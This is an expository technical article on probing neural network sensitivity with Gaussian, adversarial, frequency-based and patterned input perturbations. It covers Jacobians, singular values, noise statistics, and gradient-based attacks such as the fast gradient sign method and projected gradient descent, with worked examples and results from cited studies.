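# Gaussian, adversarial, frequency and patterned input perturbations as probes of neural network sensitivity

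## What an input perturbation measures

An input perturbation is a change, usually small, to a neural network's input, such as faint noise over a photograph or a few typos in a question. Researchers use perturbations to measure the network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output or internal state changes in response. Security researchers look for tiny edits that make a classifier mislabel an image, and engineers check whether a model will still work with camera noise or bad spelling. Novak, Bahri and colleagues compared thousands of image classifiers and found that the less sensitive ones tended to do better on images outside their training set (*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, 2018). Wu, Zhao and Wang perturbed the inputs of language models to work out which base model a modified copy descends from (*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection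 and Family Classification*, 2025).

Most of the perturbations discussed here belong to one of four families: Gaussian noise, adversarial perturbations, frequency-based changes, and fixed patterns such as sine waves. These families can give quite different sensitivities for the same network without any of the measurements being wrong, because they change the input in different directions. A network may react strongly to a change in one direction and hardly at all to an equally large change in another.

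### Layers and the Jacobian

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer transforms a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the result on. We write x for the input and hₗ for the vector of activations that layer l outputs. The last vector holds one score per class in an image classifier, and one score per possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model.

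Now add a perturbation δ, so that the network receives x + δ, and write h′ₗ for the new activations at layer l. If δ is small, then

h′ₗ − hₗ ≈ Jₗ δ

where Jₗ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each activation in layer l with respect to each input coordinate. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, get this formula for a classifier's output from a Taylor expansion. The terms it drops shrink with the square of the perturbation, so halving δ halves the predicted response and cuts the error to roughly a quarter.

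By the chain rule, Jₗ is the product of the Jacobians of the individual layers up to l, so the same formula can be used to study a single layer or any stretch of layers. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) applies it between any two layers of an image classifier. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the approximation to the last step of a language model, from hidden state to next-token probabilities.

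A network's Jacobian varies with the input at which it is computed. Novak and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, measured its Jacobian along paths through the space of images, and found that the norm was much lower near the training images than away from them. Any single sensitivity figure for a network is therefore an average over some set of inputs, and its value depends on which inputs are chosen.

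### Norms and singular values

Comparing responses requires a measure of size. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. A perturbation that moves each of 100 coordinates by 0.1 has an L2 norm of 1 and an L∞ norm of 0.1, whereas one that moves a single coordinate by 1 has a norm of 1 by either measure. Image researchers often set an L∞ limit such as 8/255, which allows each pixel value to move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Norms below are L2 unless the text says otherwise. The gain of a perturbation is the norm of the response divided by the norm of the perturbation.

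Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, and so on, which it sends to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by its own factor. These factors are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Two summaries of them recur throughout the subject:

- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁. No perturbation can have a higher gain than this under the linear formula.
- The Frobenius norm is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. It sets the average response to random directions.

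*Chaos in reason* (2026) computes both the spectral norm, which measures expansion in the most expansive direction, and the expected expansion of perturbations with no preferred direction, for the blocks of a trained language model. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves that, for common types of layer, the spectral norm of a network's Jacobian cannot exceed the product of the spectral norms of the network's weight matrices. This bound can be very loose because it assumes that every layer's most stretched direction lines up with the next layer's.

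A network's accuracy on clean data gives little indication of its sensitivity to perturbations. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with and without a penalty on the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian. Test accuracy was nearly the same, at 98.9% without the penalty and 99.0% with it. The norm was 32.9 without the penalty and 1.1 with it, so the unpenalized network was about thirty times as sensitive by this measure.

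Singular values measure how much a layer stretches activations, but not how it rotates them. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examines the Jacobians of single blocks in three trained transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and finds that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian come in complex-conjugate pairs, which means that the blocks rotate activations as well as stretching them. This rotation does not affect the gain of one layer, but it matters over several layers because it determines whether a direction stretched by one layer is stretched again by the next.

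### A layer with 100 inputs

Suppose a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has a Jacobian with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. The Jacobian's spectral norm is 10, and its Frobenius norm is √(100 + 99), or about 14.1. The sensitive input direction, v₁, is the one with singular value 10. This example does not yet specify what kind of input change v₁ corresponds to.

Send in a perturbation of norm 1 at an angle θ to v₁. The part along v₁ has length cos θ and comes out ten times as long; the rest has length sin θ and comes out unchanged. The gain is therefore

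√(100 cos²θ + sin²θ) = √(1 + 99 cos²θ).

The gain is 10 along v₁, 7.1 at 45 degrees from it, 5.1 at 60 degrees, 2.0 at 80 degrees, and 1 at a right angle. These perturbations all have the same size and enter the same layer at the same input, so the layer's sensitivity has no definite value until someone specifies a direction or a distribution of directions.

The four families are four ways of doing that:

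- Gaussian noise draws every coordinate independently from a bell curve, so that no direction is more likely than another (in the example, a typical gain of about 1.4).
- An adversarial perturbation comes from a search, usually guided by the network's own gradients, for the direction that does the most damage within a limit on size (ideally, a gain of 10).
- A frequency-based perturbation adds or removes a chosen band of frequencies, such as the fine detail or the broad shading of an image.
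- A patterned perturbation is a template that the experimenter fixes beforehand, such as a sinusoid.

For frequency bands and patterns, the gain in the example can be anywhere from 1 to 10, depending on how close the chosen directions are to v₁.

The same dependence appears in full-size networks. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, interpolates between random and adversarial directions. He takes the direction v found by an attack, adds κ times v to a Gaussian vector, and rescales the sum to the size of the original attack. At κ = 0 the result is random noise, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. On a ResNet-50 image classifier, a standard twenty-step attack with an L∞ limit of 4/255 changed the prediction on essentially every image the network had classified correctly. When κ was the fourth root of the number of input dimensions, which biases the noise only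 mildly toward the attack direction, perturbations of the same size caused errors 1.5% of the time. The error rate did not reach 25% until κ was about 244.

For the 100-input layer, we can work out the effect of κ by hand, using v₁ as the attack direction. The root-mean-square gain is about 1.4 at κ = 0, 3.3 at Rossolini's mild setting (κ ≈ 3.2 for 100 dimensions) and 7.1 at κ = 10. The gain rises smoothly, whereas Rossolini's error rate stays low over a wide range of κ, probably partly because he records whether the label changes rather than the gain.

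### What to record as the response

A probe consists of a perturbation family, a size and a readout, which is the quantity the experimenter records. Changing the readout can alter a result as much as changing the family.

| Readout | Formula |
|---|---|
| Output change | ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with f(x) the network's output |
| Error rate | share of perturbed inputs whose predicted label differs from the true label |
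| Relative activation change at layer l | ‖h′ₗ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖ |
| Cosine divergence at layer l | 1 − (hₗ · h′ₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖h′ₗ‖) |
| Weight-gradient norm at layer l | Frobenius norm of ∂L/∂Wₗ, with L a loss and Wₗ the layer's weights |

A perturbation affects the error rate only if it changes the predicted label, which requires closing the gap between the top score and the runner-up. An input with a wide gap can therefore undergo a large output change without being counted as an error. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, instead fix a direction, or a set of directions, and record the smallest perturbation norm that changes the label, so a small value means high sensitivity.

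Measuring only a network's output does not show which layers amplify a perturbation and which suppress it. *The Shape of Noise* criticises the standard image corruption benchmarks for this reason, since they report only an average error. Measuring the relative activation change at each layer is the most direct remedy. Arora and colleagues inject Gaussian noise at one layer, with a norm equal to 10% of the norm of that layer's input. At every later layer, they divide the norm of the resulting change in activations by ‖hₗ‖, the norm of the original activations, because activation norms can differ greatly between layers.

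Cosine divergence measures only the angle between the clean and the perturbed activations. If a perturbation doubles every activation in a layer, the relative change is 1 and the cosine divergence is 0. Cosine divergence also shrinks small responses more than large ones. Suppose the activation vector in the 100-input example has length 50 and the response is perpendicular to it. A unit perturbation along v₁ then gives a relative change of 0.2 and a cosine divergence of about 0.019, while one along any of the other singular directions gives 0.02 and 0.0002. The ratio between the two directions is 10 in relative change and nearly 100 in cosine divergence, so a plot of cosine divergence can make moderate differences in relative change look large.

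A large internal change also does not imply many errors. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, fed misspelled arithmetic problems to language models and measured the cosine divergence of hidden states averaged over the text. The final-layer divergence was 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5 and 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3-8B, depending on the type of typo. Although Llama's hidden states changed more, it kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi kept only 60–72%.

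All the readouts so far track the perturbation forward, comparing a perturbed run with a clean run or with the correct label. The weight-gradient norm measures how strongly the loss would respond to a change in the weights, with the perturbed input held fixed. For a layer that multiplies an incoming vector a by a weight matrix, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the outer product of a with g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Its Frobenius norm is ‖g‖ times ‖a‖. The perturbation affects this norm only by changing a and g. The norm doesn't subtract a clean run from a perturbed one, and it is generally above zero even when δ = 0. Wu and colleagues use this readout for their layer scores, with the length of the layer's own output as the loss.

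This measure may not reliably identify the layers that matter. Labiosa and colleagues used a version of it, along with a measure of the rank of the weights, to predict where a small trainable add-on would best repair a model's handling of typos. Both measures correlated with the results on the first three models. On a new model, Qwen2.5-7B, both measures indicated layers 8 to 11, but placing the add-on there gave the worst result, a loss of 7.8 percentage points.

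### Where the linear picture ends

The approximation Jₗ δ holds for small changes, but how small depends on the network. A ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network built from ReLUs is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and the approximation can fail when a perturbation crosses from one region into another. Novak and colleagues point out that sensitivity therefore involves both how the output changes within a region and how readily a perturbation crosses into another. The Jacobian of the scores gives the first exactly but does not measure the second. Arora and colleagues bound the departure from linearity when some units switch on or off, and find it mild in a trained image classifier for noise that resembles Gaussian noise. Their guarantee is weaker for noise that lines up with the weights, so the linear approximation may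 fail sooner in adversarial directions than in random ones.

Large perturbations can also hide differences in sensitivity by saturating the network's units. Suppose the 100-input layer feeds tanh units, which level off at 1, and the response to each singular direction affects a single unit that starts at zero. At a perturbation norm of 0.01, the direction v₁ gives a final response ten times that of any other singular direction. At a norm of 1, the two responses are about 1.00 and 0.76, so most of the contrast is gone. *APEX* (2026) applies increasingly large noise to image classifiers and finds that the output distributions for different images converge on a single distribution. A sensitivity score measured with noise that large describes the network's behaviour on noise and gives little information about its behaviour near x.

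Text cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small δ. One can add a little noise to the token vectors, and the Jacobian then applies, but in general the result corresponds to no sentence. Real perturbations of text replace characters, words or tokens, and an experimenter sets a rate of edits where an image researcher would set a norm. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Perturbations Propagate* that a typo can also change how the text splits into tokens, so the tenth vector in the perturbed run may no longer correspond to the tenth in the clean run. They cut both texts to 128 tokens, which makes the matrices the same size but does not restore the match. Even their adversarial test uses the linear formula only to shortlist 50 replacements for each token from the gradient. The model then has to process the candidates before the attack picks one.

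A larger perturbation does not always produce a larger response. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters in GPT-2's input at random, the model's average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when it predicts the text less well, rose from 3.9 to 7.2. Replacing 50% raised it only to 6.7. But the difference between the texts the model generated from clean and corrupted input grew from 0.88 at 30% to 0.93 at 50%, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

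## Gaussian noise as a measure of average sensitivity

Probing a network with zero-mean Gaussian noise requires choosing only one number, the standard deviation σ. (Below, σ without a subscript is this standard deviation; σ₁, σ₂ and so on are still singular values.) The probe takes little compute because it needs only forward passes through the network, without gradients or access to the weights. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a black-box measure of this kind, which suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given perturbation of its inputs.

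### The average response

Let η be the noise and J the Jacobian of the layer or stretch of layers under study. The squared length of the response Jη equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix Jηηᵀ Jᵀ. Averaging over draws of the noise gives

E‖Jη‖² = tr(J E[ηηᵀ] Jᵀ) = σ² tr(JJᵀ) = σ²‖J‖_F².

The second step holds because each coordinate of the noise has variance σ² and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so E[ηηᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix. The last step holds because the trace of JJᵀ is the sum of the squared entries of J. The noise does not need to be Gaussian for this result. Adding either +σ or −σ to each coordinate, chosen independently with equal probability, would give the same average.

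With d inputs, the noise has a mean squared length of dσ², so the root-mean-square gain is ‖J‖_F/√d. For the 100-input layer this is √(199/100), or about 1.41, even though the gain along v₁ is 10. That direction supplies about half of the mean squared response, but the root-mean-square gain is still low because, on average, only a hundredth of the noise's squared length lies along v₁.

A layer whose 100 singular values all equalled 1.41 would have the same root-mean-square gain as the running example but no especially sensitive direction. The spread of gains between draws distinguishes the two layers. In the uniform layer, every draw has a gain of 1.41. In the running example, the median gain is about 1.2, one draw in twenty exceeds 2.2, and fewer than one in a million reaches 5. Because of this spread, the mean squared gain in the running example still has a standard error of about 7% after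 100 draws.

### Why one draw resembles another

When the number of inputs d is large, choosing σ nearly fixes the norm, or length, of the noise. The squared length is a sum of d independent terms and has mean dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2d), so its fluctuations shrink relative to its mean as d grows. The length itself stays close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ however large d is. At σ = 0.1, noise on 100 inputs has a length of about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the typical length for these images as 5.54 at the same σ, and the standard deviation is still about 0.07.

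Each draw is also nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. Two draws are nearly perpendicular to each other for the same reason, so their pixel patterns are almost unrelated. They can still produce nearly the same gain when many singular directions contribute to a layer's response, because the fluctuations largely cancel. This averaging can also make different layers look alike, which a later section examines. The gain varies more between draws in the running example because so much of the response comes from a single direction.

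### Noise relative to the signal

How much the noise disturbs later layers depends on its size relative to the signal it travels with. Arora and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of a map M at an input x as the average of

‖M(x + ‖x‖η) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖²

over Gaussian noise η with σ = 1. When M is a matrix, this equals ‖M‖_F²‖x‖²/‖Mx‖². The proof is short. The noise changes the output by ‖x‖Mη, whose mean squared length is ‖x‖²‖M‖_F² by the derivation above, and dividing by ‖Mx‖² gives the formula. Since ‖Mx‖ cannot exceed the spectral norm times ‖x‖, the noise sensitivity is at least the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, a ratio known as the stable rank.

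In the running example the stable rank is 199/100, or 1.99, and a signal along v₁ attains this minimum. Suppose we add noise whose length is 10% of that signal's. The layer makes the signal ten times as long and the noise about 1.41 times as long, so the noise falls to about 1.4% of the signal. If a signal of the same length instead lies along one of the other singular directions, the same layer leaves its length unchanged, and the same noise grows to about 14% of it.

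Arora and colleagues trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 to a validation accuracy of 92.45%. When they added the 10% noise described earlier at different layers, the relative change in activations fell rapidly through the layers that followed. The noise itself need not have shrunk, because a layer can amplify the noise and still reduce its relative size if it amplifies the signal more.

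Training appears to produce much of this stability. Arora and colleagues computed a "cushion" for each layer, which is high when the layer's weight matrix has low sensitivity to noise even on the training image where it is most sensitive. The cushions were much larger in the trained VGG-19 than in a network with random weights, especially from the eighth layer on. They also trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, once with correct labels and once with shuffled labels, and the cushions were larger with correct labels. Real images therefore seem to produce signals that line up with the directions a trained layer stretches strongly.

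That alignment does not protect against a perturbation in the same direction. In the running example, a perturbation along v₁ with 10% of the signal's length at the layer's input still has 10% of the signal's length at the output, about seven times as much as random noise of equal input length would have.

### How long random noise must be to change a label

If an input lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary, the surface where a classifier switches labels, the shortest perturbation that changes the label is perpendicular to the boundary and has length r. In a d-dimensional input space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√d with that perpendicular, so a perturbation along it must be about √d times as long to change the label.

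Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers with two classes. If the noise may change the label in at most 1% of draws, their bounds put its maximum length between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the average length of an adversarial perturbation. They also measured both lengths for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. Adversarial perturbations had an average length of 0.08, while random noise could reach 0.97, about 12 times as long. For images of d = 784 pixels, the bounds on this ratio are about 9 and 30. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, less than the length of random noise the classifier could tolerate.

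"Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise" (Fawzi et al., 2016) extends the √d result to many classes and to curved boundaries. It also covers an intermediate case, semi-random noise, in which one picks a random m-dimensional subspace and searches it for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. A random subspace captures about √(m/d) of the length of the perpendicular, so the required perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted adversarial one. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10, however large d is. For VGG-19, whose standard ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, the factor is about 388 for a single random direction but only 10 for a search through a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions.

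The theorem applies to curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at a point without crossing it. This radius must be at least about 5d/m times the distance from the input to the boundary. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of nearby classes, so sharp corners where several classes meet do not violate it.

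They tested the prediction on four networks, averaging over 1,000 images and drawing a new subspace for each. The table gives the measured factor divided by √(d/m), with its standard deviation, so 1.00 means the measurement matches the prediction exactly.

| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
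| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is close, but the table stops at subspaces with 1% of the dimensions and omits the case of a single random direction, where the curvature condition is strictest. Fawzi and colleagues checked that condition only on two-dimensional slices of the boundary, and their estimate satisfied it for subspaces with as few as d/1000 dimensions. Their evidence for large networks is therefore weaker for purely random noise than for semi-random noise.

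Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, analyse Gaussian noise and report that their predictions match the behaviour of deep image classifiers. Their formula also explains the √d factor. For a flat boundary, the factor is of the order of one over the square root of the share of the noise's variance that lies along the direction perpendicular to it. Independent noise has equal variance in every direction, so the share is 1/d and the factor is √d. Noise with a tenth of its variance along the perpendicular would give a factor of about 3, even in a million dimensions. Gaussian noise is therefore mild because its coordinates are independent, and correlated noise, such as noise restricted to a frequency band, can be much harsher.

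### Estimating the distance to the nearest error

Despite the large gap between random and adversarial perturbations, the error rate under noise carries information about the worst case. For a flat boundary, only the component of the noise along the perpendicular matters, and that component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the distance to the boundary is therefore

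r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Ford and colleagues give an example: an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image the noise itself has length 5.54, about 24 times as much.

They compared this formula with real classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to this error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. A network trained on adversarial examples departed most from the formula, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted.

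An error with a different label can be much closer than the estimate suggests. In one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which implied a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, with the label "indri", a kind of lemur.

The formula also requires noise strong enough to cause some errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested weaker noise in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each correctly classified image along the gradient of the loss. In the median class pair, the attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each image where it succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to a multiple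 of the attack's length. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 0.17% of these images at twice the attack's length, 2.6% at five times and 41% at ten times. Random noise caused errors on even fewer images in two pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of images, but noise ten times as long as the attack caused an error on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those.

They also prove that such failures to find an error are to be expected. If a flat boundary lies at distance r and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R, with R at least r, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

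½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound is 30% with 100 inputs and about one in ten million with 3,072. (Their theory has an exception: in a model where the two classes touch with no gap between them, the chance of an error does not vanish as the dimension grows.)

By that bound, noise at ten times the attack length should have changed the predictions for far fewer than 41% of the CIFAR-10 images. The discrepancy probably arose because the attack followed a single gradient direction, so its length is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Some boundaries were probably much closer than that length, and others may have been curved.

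The two sets of results are compatible. If the decision boundary is flat, noise must be about 24 times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to cause errors 1% of the time on a CIFAR-10 image, and about 167 times as long on a standard ImageNet input. Ford and colleagues raised σ until errors appeared, so they could estimate the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times the length of the adversarial perturbation, where even a highly vulnerable image can easily produce no errors.

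### What a low response licenses

A network that responds weakly to Gaussian noise should also respond weakly to disturbances of the same kind and size, such as random sensor noise on similar images. The noise response also bounds the worst-case gain, because the spectral norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, which is √d times the root-mean-square gain. In the running example, the bound is 14.1 and the true maximum is 10, so the bound is useful. With 150,528 inputs and a root-mean-square gain of 1, some direction could have a gain of 388, so the bound rules out very little.

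Finding no errors supports a similarly modest conclusion. If 2,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image cause no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.15%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least 3σ away. The noise has a length of about 55σ, so an adversarial perturbation one-nineteenth as long could still change the label. Extending the guarantee from 3σ to 6σ by sampling alone would take about three billion draws for that one image, which is far more computation than a search for the worst direction needs.

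## Adversarial perturbations as a measure of worst-case sensitivity

An adversarial probe searches for the worst direction instead of sampling directions at random. The experimenter sets a limit ε on the norm of the perturbation and chooses a loss L, a number that rises as the network's response gets worse. The search then tries to

maximise L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The allowed perturbations fill a ball under the L2 norm and a cube under the L∞ norm, and researchers call both norm balls. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Finding the exact worst case is rarely practical for a large network, so the methods below approximate it. The response they find is a lower bound on the worst case, so a poor search makes a network look less sensitive than it is.

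### One step along the gradient

For a small perturbation, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ, where g = ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under an L∞ limit, we can choose each coordinate of δ separately, and gᵀδ is largest when every coordinate moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs only one forward and one backward pass. If the n coordinates of g have an average absolute value of m, the predicted rise in the loss is εmn, so it grows with the input dimension even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. If the coordinates of g are similar in size, random signs would typically change the loss by only about εm√n. This is smaller by a factor of √n, which is the √d gap from the previous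 section.

The best single step under an L2 limit is along the gradient itself, δ = εg/‖g‖. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as the Fast Gradient L2 method.

The sign method is exact for logistic regression, whose score is a linear function of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A maxout network, which is not linear, misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits at the same limit.

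They took results like these as evidence that networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one, so the gradient at x can become a poor guide before the step is complete.

### Repeated steps

Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L∞ version as

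xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the norm ball to the nearest point inside it. For the L∞ norm, this means clipping each coordinate of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε. For the L2 norm, it means shrinking a perturbation that is too long until its length is ε. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

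The loss has many local maxima, so the result could depend heavily on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. The size of the worst response was repeatable, but there was no single worst direction. Comparing the directions found in two networks therefore first needs a baseline from two runs on the same network. These runs cannot rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss that gradient steps rarely reach.

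The measured sensitivity also depends on the number of attack steps. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an ImageNet classifier that they had trained to resist such attacks. With an L∞ limit of 16 on the 256-level pixel scale, its accuracy was 55.7% after 10 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.6% after 2,000. Reporting only the 10-step figure would have understated the network's sensitivity by 13 percentage points.

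### When gradients mislead the search

More steps do not help if the gradients carry no useful information. Suppose we round every output of the 100-input layer to the nearest whole number. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the search has no direction to follow, but a perturbation of norm 1 along v₁ still changes the output by roughly 10. Some defences against attacks have a similar effect, known as gradient masking. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that such defences make adversarial examples harder to construct from the network's own gradients but leave the network vulnerable to examples made on other networks.

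Testing a network on adversarial examples made from another network is a useful check on whether an attack has found the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on fast gradient sign examples. It then misclassified 17.9% of the examples made from its own gradients and 19.6% of those made from the original network. Because the perturbations from the original network caused more errors within the same size limit, the one-step attack on the trained network's own gradients must have missed some of its sensitivity.

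Another check is to search without gradients, by trying changes and keeping those that help. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, did this for a classifier paired with a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, the system correctly classified or rejected 97.6% of images under a gradient-free search with 1,000 queries per image, but only 21–23% under a gradient-based attack on both the classifier and the detector. The gradient-based attack did far more damage, so there was no sign of gradient masking, although the gradient-free search was more likely to fail because it did not use the detector's score. The simplest check is a matched-norm control, which compares the attack with random noise of the same norm. If the noise causes more errors, the search has failed.

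### The smallest perturbation that changes the label

A fixed limit on perturbation size can hide differences between networks. If an attack changes every label within the limit, the error rate is 100% whether the perturbations had to be as large as the limit or only a tenth of that size. Minimal-norm search avoids this by looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

For a linear classifier, let m be the gap between the top score and the runner-up, and let w be the gradient of that gap with respect to the input. The shortest L2 perturbation that closes the gap points opposite to w and has length m/‖w‖. Under the L∞ norm, the smallest size is m divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. In the running example, suppose the gap is 5 and shrinks one for one with the layer's response along v₁. A perturbation of norm 0.5 along v₁ then closes the gap, because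 the layer amplifies it to 5.

Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation for a deep network requires a numerical search. Liao and colleagues describe an early method that minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. One can also repeat projected gradient descent at different values of ε to narrow down the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. Both methods give only an upper bound on the true minimum length, so a weak search again understates sensitivity.

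### The most sensitive direction of a layer

To measure a layer rather than a classifier, we can use the norm of the layer's response as the loss. For a linear layer with an L2 limit, this problem has an exact solution. Write the perturbation as δ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where v₁, v₂, … are the right singular vectors (the perpendicular input directions from the first section). The layer stretches each part separately, so

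‖Jδ‖² = σ₁²c₁² + σ₂²c₂² + … ≤ σ₁²(c₁² + c₂² + …) = σ₁²‖δ‖².

The two sides are equal when δ lies along v₁, the top right singular vector. The maximum gain is therefore σ₁, which is 10 in the running example, compared with a root-mean-square gain of 1.41 for Gaussian noise.

The power method can find v₁ without computing all the singular vectors. The gradient of ‖Jδ‖² is 2JᵀJδ, so the method repeatedly multiplies δ by JᵀJ and rescales it. It has to start from a random perturbation because the gradient is zero at δ = 0. In the running example, a typical random start has a cosine of 0.1 with v₁ and a gain of 1.41. Each multiplication scales the part along v₁ by 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the gain is 9.95 after one step and 10.00 after two. Convergence is slower when σ₂ is close to σ₁, but this matters less because perturbations along v₂ then have nearly the same gain as those along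 v₁.

The choice of norm can change the result. Suppose the limit is an L∞ norm of 0.1 instead. If v₁ is spread evenly over all 100 coordinates, changing each coordinate by 0.1 with the right signs gives exactly v₁, and the response is 10. If v₁ lies along a single coordinate, the perturbation's component along v₁ is at most 0.1, and the largest possible response is 1.41. Changing every coordinate by 0.1 with random signs also gives 1.41, so the search has no advantage over noise.

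### The loss decides what "worst" means

An attack designed to change the label does not generally follow v₁. The layer sends v₁ and v₂ to the output directions u₁ and u₂. If the gap between the top two scores depends only on the response along u₂, the best label attack runs along v₂, where the layer's gain is 1. A perturbation of the same size along v₁ changes the layer's output ten times as much but does not change the gap. If the gap depends on both responses but ten times as strongly on the one along u₂, the best label attack lies at 45 degrees to v₁ and has a gain of 7.1.

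McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, give the general rule for small perturbations. A perturbation along v₁, the top right singular vector of the Jacobian for a set of outputs, changes each output by a fraction |cos φ| of the largest change that a perturbation of the same size could produce, where φ is the angle between v₁ and that output's gradient. Measuring each layer's response to a label attack therefore shows how one damaging perturbation passes through the network, but not the worst case for each layer.

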